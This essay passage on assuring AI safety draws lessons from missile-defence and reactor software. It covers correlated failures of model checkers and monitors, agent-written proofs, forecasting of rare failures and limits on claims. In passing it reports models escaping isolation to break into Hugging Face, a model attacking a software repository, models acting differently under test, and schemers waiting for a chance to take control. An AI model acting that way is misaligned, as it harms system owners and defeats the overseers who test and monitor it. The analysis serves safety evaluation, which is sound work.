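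Even knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to tell how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each fail on 10 questions in 100, and each pair has one failure in common. The three pairs may all share the same question, in which case all three models fail on it. Or each pair may share a different question, in which case at least one model is right on every question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot distinguish such cases. In Chen's data, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also have looked like a failure by every model.

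For an AI company, the most relevant case is one model checking another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of their comparisons, but joint errors only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. They concluded that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

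That conclusion may not hold for very accurate checkers. If the filter and the checker from the earlier example each miss 1 request in 100 and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss about 1 in 270. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1 in 10,000, so nearly all of the risk comes from the correlation. Nobody knows whether a correlation measured on ordinary questions would hold for dangerous requests, and an attacker would search for requests that get past both.

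Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Researchers ask two models to label both "sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two" as true or false. If both models label both statements true, both have made a mistake. But if both label the false statement true and the true one false, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

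Protections of different kinds are more likely to fail independently than two language models are. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used several kinds when it ran a team of 1,000 agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access. A classifier checked every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. The classifier and the monitor might make the same mistakes, but an argument that fooled them both would not give an agent internet access.

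### Proving the critical part

Program size limits formal verification much less than it did in 1985, when Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. Experts later verified larger programs, such as the CompCert compiler, but verified software stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

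AI agents can now do much of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with a much shorter proof, though it started with a list of 60 statements to prove and some results from the earlier work.

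In October, the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents in checking a larger proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems to resolve in the published proof.

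These proofs have more lines than early estimates for all of SDI's software. The comparison is limited, because a line of proof is not equivalent to a line of code, and a theorem, unlike software, does not change while people are using it. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write verified software, points out that changing one part of a large program can invalidate proofs throughout the rest.

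Researchers are already applying agents to real software. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents working on a proof of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The researchers do not fully trust most of the specifications for individual functions. If two specifications conflict, the proof checker rejects the theorem about the whole system, and the agents have to correct them. That theorem still has to match what people want.

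A program with a valid proof can still be wrong if its specification is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One program, part of the key-exchange method FrodoKEM, had a defect because its specification did not match the published standard. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review caught the errors that the proofs missed.

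*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) suggests that engineers can stop reading the program and concentrate on a specification of perhaps 25 lines. This idea is attractive when a specification that short is enough. One line was enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to Anthropic, it was the only Lean that people wrote for the project. A separate program confirmed that the line matched the statement in Lean's main mathematical library.

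Nobody can write a comparable specification for "the model will not help anyone start a pandemic", and faster proofs do not solve this problem. Whether an answer helps depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next, and none of this is in the program.

Engineers can specify some of the software around the model, though. A specification might require that programs inside the sandbox send data out only through one approved channel, or that a person approve each payment before it goes out. Proving that the software meets these requirements would resemble the Eastport panel's suggestion of proving the code that released weapons. It would be worth doing, since OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. But it might not have prevented the four incidents at Anthropic, where a configuration error had left the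 internet connection open, because a proof that the sandbox obeys its configuration doesn't show that the configuration is right.

### Counting failure-free use

Suppose a company has records of 10 million conversations with a model and finds no severe failure in any of them. By the formula used for Darlington's reactor software, the company can be 99 percent confident that severe failures happen less often than about once in 2.2 million conversations. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 460 severe failures in a billion further conversations.

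Even that conclusion assumes that the next billion conversations resemble the first 10 million. Suppose only one conversation in a million gives the model a real opportunity to copy itself to another company's computers. The first 10 million would then include about ten such opportunities. If the model took none of them, the company could be 99 percent confident only that the model takes fewer than 37 percent of such opportunities, because a model that takes 37 percent would still decline ten in a row about 1 percent of the time. If a new tool creates an opportunity that never arose before, the 10 million conversations provide no direct evidence about it.

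Researchers have found ways to learn more from a small number of tests. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each test request, even when that probability is tiny. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows, and extends the trend using extreme value theory, the statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods.

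In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of a million requests will have about a 1 percent chance. The company could predict this before anyone had seen a harmful answer.

The paper checked its forecasts on sets of requests up to 1,000 times larger than the test sets, but it did not study what happens when people start making different kinds of requests. It suggests building tests from records of past use or a small trial release, which is good advice for a chatbot whose users want similar things from month to month.

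*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, estimated the risks for 30 percent of the wordings, and used those estimates to forecast the risks for the rest fairly reliably. This was an easier test than a real release would be, because the remaining wordings were little more than twice as numerous as those used for the estimates. If the researchers divided the wordings at random, nearly every original request would also have had wordings in both groups.

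These methods should help with misuse, because attackers often succeed by trying many wordings of a request that the model usually refuses. They are much weaker against a model that behaves well until it recognizes a real chance to take control. Its probability of misbehaving could be close to zero on every test, so there would be no upward trend to extrapolate.

### What a simulation can be checked against

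Safeguard's engineers could check their simulations against real missile flights, but SDIO had no real battle to compare with its simulations. For some kinds of harm, AI evaluators are better able than SDIO was to check their results against real events.

Hacking is probably the easiest case to simulate. A practice network can run the same software as a real one, so evaluators can reproduce a real network far more accurately than anyone could reproduce a nuclear attack. They can also check the copy by trying the same attack on a real network whose owner has agreed. Biological weapons are much harder, because a simulated experiment is only as accurate as the biology programmed into it, and nobody can check it by releasing a dangerous virus. Evaluators could check some of the laboratory steps with a harmless organism, but they would have to infer the rest.

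The model's conduct needs a different check, because a model may act differently if it detects that the setting is artificial. Evaluators can mix records of tests with records of real use and ask the model to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing, the test is probably realistic, unless the model is hiding its ability to tell the difference. Evaluators can also restart a model from points in a real incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This gives them a record of what happened under real conditions, which SDIO never had. But such a record only covers situations that have already occurred, and nobody has a record of a model with a real chance to overpower people.

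Another problem is that AI models used to run the simulation may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. Developers often have one model play the user and another grade the result. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. A model that invents test situations could similarly leave out those the tested model fails to consider. Parnas had objected to simulated attacks for the same reason.

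### Certifying a smaller claim

Missile defense programs often went ahead by promising less. AI companies can also promise less by limiting who may use a model, what it may do or how capable they make it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore has to show that Fable's safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, and that the organizations it approves for Mythos are trustworthy and will protect their access. Both are easier to show than that the model could not help with an attack. But both claims are about misuse by people, and vetting customers does not address the possibility that the model will do harm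 on its own, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a public software repository.

A limit on a model's permissions is easier to support with evidence, because ordinary software can enforce it. If a company claims that a model can read a customer's files but cannot change them, engineers can test the access controls and perhaps prove them correct. A claim that a model lacks some ability is more fragile because, as Lee and colleagues explain, further training or a new way of giving instructions can change what the model does after its developers have assessed it.

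People can end up using a system beyond the conditions that any of these claims cover. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had run for far longer than its designers intended. Its computer kept track of the running time, but nobody had programmed it to warn the crew. Similarly, a company might test one agent on hour-long tasks, and a customer might then run 1,000 agents together for a day. Anthropic's 1,000 agents shared notes and divided up work through a common database. Tests of a single agent would not show whether a mistake in those notes could mislead hundreds of others.

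A company could reduce this risk by stating the limits of its claim precisely, including the model version, the tools the model can use, the number of copies and the task length. Software could raise an alarm when someone exceeds a limit, and the company could stop that use until it had done new tests. Customers will often want to go beyond the limits because the model is useful there, so somebody has to be willing to refuse them. Otherwise the claim becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

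A limit also has to hold if the model tries to get around it, which is reasonable to expect of a model that cannot defeat its sandbox. If the model were the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the claim that it will stay within its permissions would be almost as hard to support as the claim that it is safe.

### Who judged the evidence

Whether a limit or a test result is good enough also depends on who decides, and the earlier cases differ widely in this.

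| Judge | Chosen by | Evidence it could examine | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eastport panel | SDIO | Contractors' designs and its own small simulations | Could advise SDIO |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | Classified information, but no finished system | Could inform Congress |
| Canada's nuclear regulator | The government | The complete shutdown software | Could refuse a license |
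| Outside testers of AI models | Mostly the developer | A working model and, for some testers, the company's internal work | Can advise the developer |

SDIO paid the Eastport panel's members, but they still called the contractors' designs infeasible. The arrangement affected which question they answered more than how honestly they answered it. SDIO wanted to know how to build the software, so they answered that question.

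The Office of Technology Assessment had no program to defend, so it could openly doubt the software. But it could not require SDIO to run any tests, and SDIO later postponed even the tests it could have run on the ground.

Canada's regulator could keep the reactor from starting, so the companies produced evidence that did not exist when the review began. But a regulator with this power can also demand expensive work that adds little to safety, as Kelly thought this one had.

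Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, outside testers of AI models can run experiments on a system that already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute is also a government body, so it does not depend on a developer for income. But the power all of these testers have over a release is closer to the Eastport panel's than to the Canadian regulator's. If a tester asks for two more months of experiments, the developer can refuse and release the model anyway.

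Several judges are less useful if they all rely on similar AI models to read the evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three leading models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A developer, an outside tester and a regulator could therefore all approve a model because their AI graders had missed the same problem. People who read a sample of the test records themselves might catch it, especially if the developer cannot predict which part they will choose, as with Darlington's redesigned software.
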